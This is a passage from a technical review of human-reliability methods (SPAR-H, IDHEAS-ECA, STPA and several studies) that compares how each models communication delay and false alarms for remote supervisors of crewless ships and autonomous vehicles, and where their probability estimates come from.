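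Car makers assess hazards under the standard ISO 26262, which rates how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people can control the hazard. A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, and "normally controllable" if at least 90 per cent could. Delay would lower the controllability rating for a remotely driven car, and simulator studies could show by how much. The rating has no obvious way to account for the gradual loss of trust that false alarms cause. Chaal and colleagues also mention a 2022 study by Wang and others, which used part of an STPA to build a Bayesian network for an autonomous vehicle, but that study was about the vehicle's reliability rather than a remote supervisor's decisions.

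### Adding or multiplying

The methods differ in where delay and false alarms enter, how they scale them, and where their numbers come from.

| Method | Delay | False alarms | Source of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | Available time, relative to the time needed | Quality of the interface, in four states | Mostly an older nuclear handbook |
| IDHEAS-ECA | Chance that time runs out | Reliability of information | Experiments, simulators, operations and experts |
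| STPA | A late command, or a cause of other unsafe ones | Wrong feedback | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | No factor | No factor; ignored alerts are the closest | Expert ratings |
| Li and colleagues | No factor; the link works or fails | Sensor faults and cyberattacks | Expert questionnaire |
| Thieme and Utne | Three states, in seconds | Three states, as a share of all messages | The researchers' judgement and two operators' ratings |

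How a model combines delay and false alarms can matter more than any of these differences. Suppose an operator errs 1 per cent of the time in good conditions, and 10 per cent of the time with either a slow link or many false alarms. When both are present, a weighted average like Thieme and Utne's gives 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 per cent. Li and colleagues treat causes as separate ways to fail, which gives 18 per cent. SPAR-H multiplies the two tenfold increases, which gives 100 per cent, or 50 per cent with its correction.

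None of these rules is right in every case. Adding the two effects is reasonable when a late picture and a false alarm cause unrelated mistakes, but it underestimates the danger, sometimes badly, when both use up the same few seconds. SPAR-H allows for this compounding, but it applies the same multipliers whether or not the two problems compete for time. For a supervisor with a deadline, the calculation in IDHEAS-ECA is the most convincing, because the compounding follows from measurable quantities.

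### Where the numbers come from

The NRC bases IDHEAS-ECA on data from nuclear operations and simulators, work in other industries, published experiments and expert judgement. There is much less data on remote supervision, and most models of it rely on expert judgement.

Experts are good at listing what can go wrong. Experienced captains know how a watchkeeper overlooks a ship, and Zhou and colleagues' list includes errors that nobody would have found in a database. But people learn to judge probabilities by finding out how often they were right, and few captains have had that chance with crewless ships. Of the 34 people who answered Li and colleagues' questionnaire, 28 had more than ten years' experience, yet answers to a single question could differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Such answers can support a rough ranking, but not a collision probability with three significant figures.

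Simulators can show cause and effect, because the researcher can change the delay or the share of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. They are therefore the best source for the entries in a conditional probability table, such as the chance of a late takeover with 20 seconds available, but they are poor for estimating very small probabilities. In the milliAmpere2 experiment, none of about 16 supervisors with 60 seconds took over too late, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 21 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, SPAR-H's base rate for an action, researchers would need about 3,700 takeovers with none late. Simulators also cannot measure how often real links slow down or real alarms are false.

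Incident records come from real operations, but they describe the past. Li and colleagues drew on 294 reports of collisions at sea from 2015 to 2021 and kept the factors that appeared more than 15 times. These ships had their crews on board, so communication failure between ship and shore could not qualify. A model built from the reports alone would have assigned no risk to the remote link, so the researchers had to add this factor from the literature.

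Accident records also leave out the cases that ended well. If ten vehicles collided after a late answer, the risk from late answers depends on whether there were a hundred late answers or a million. Robotaxi companies don't even publish the number of requests. The records may omit the delay too, as the NTSB's preliminary account of the Austin school bus case does.
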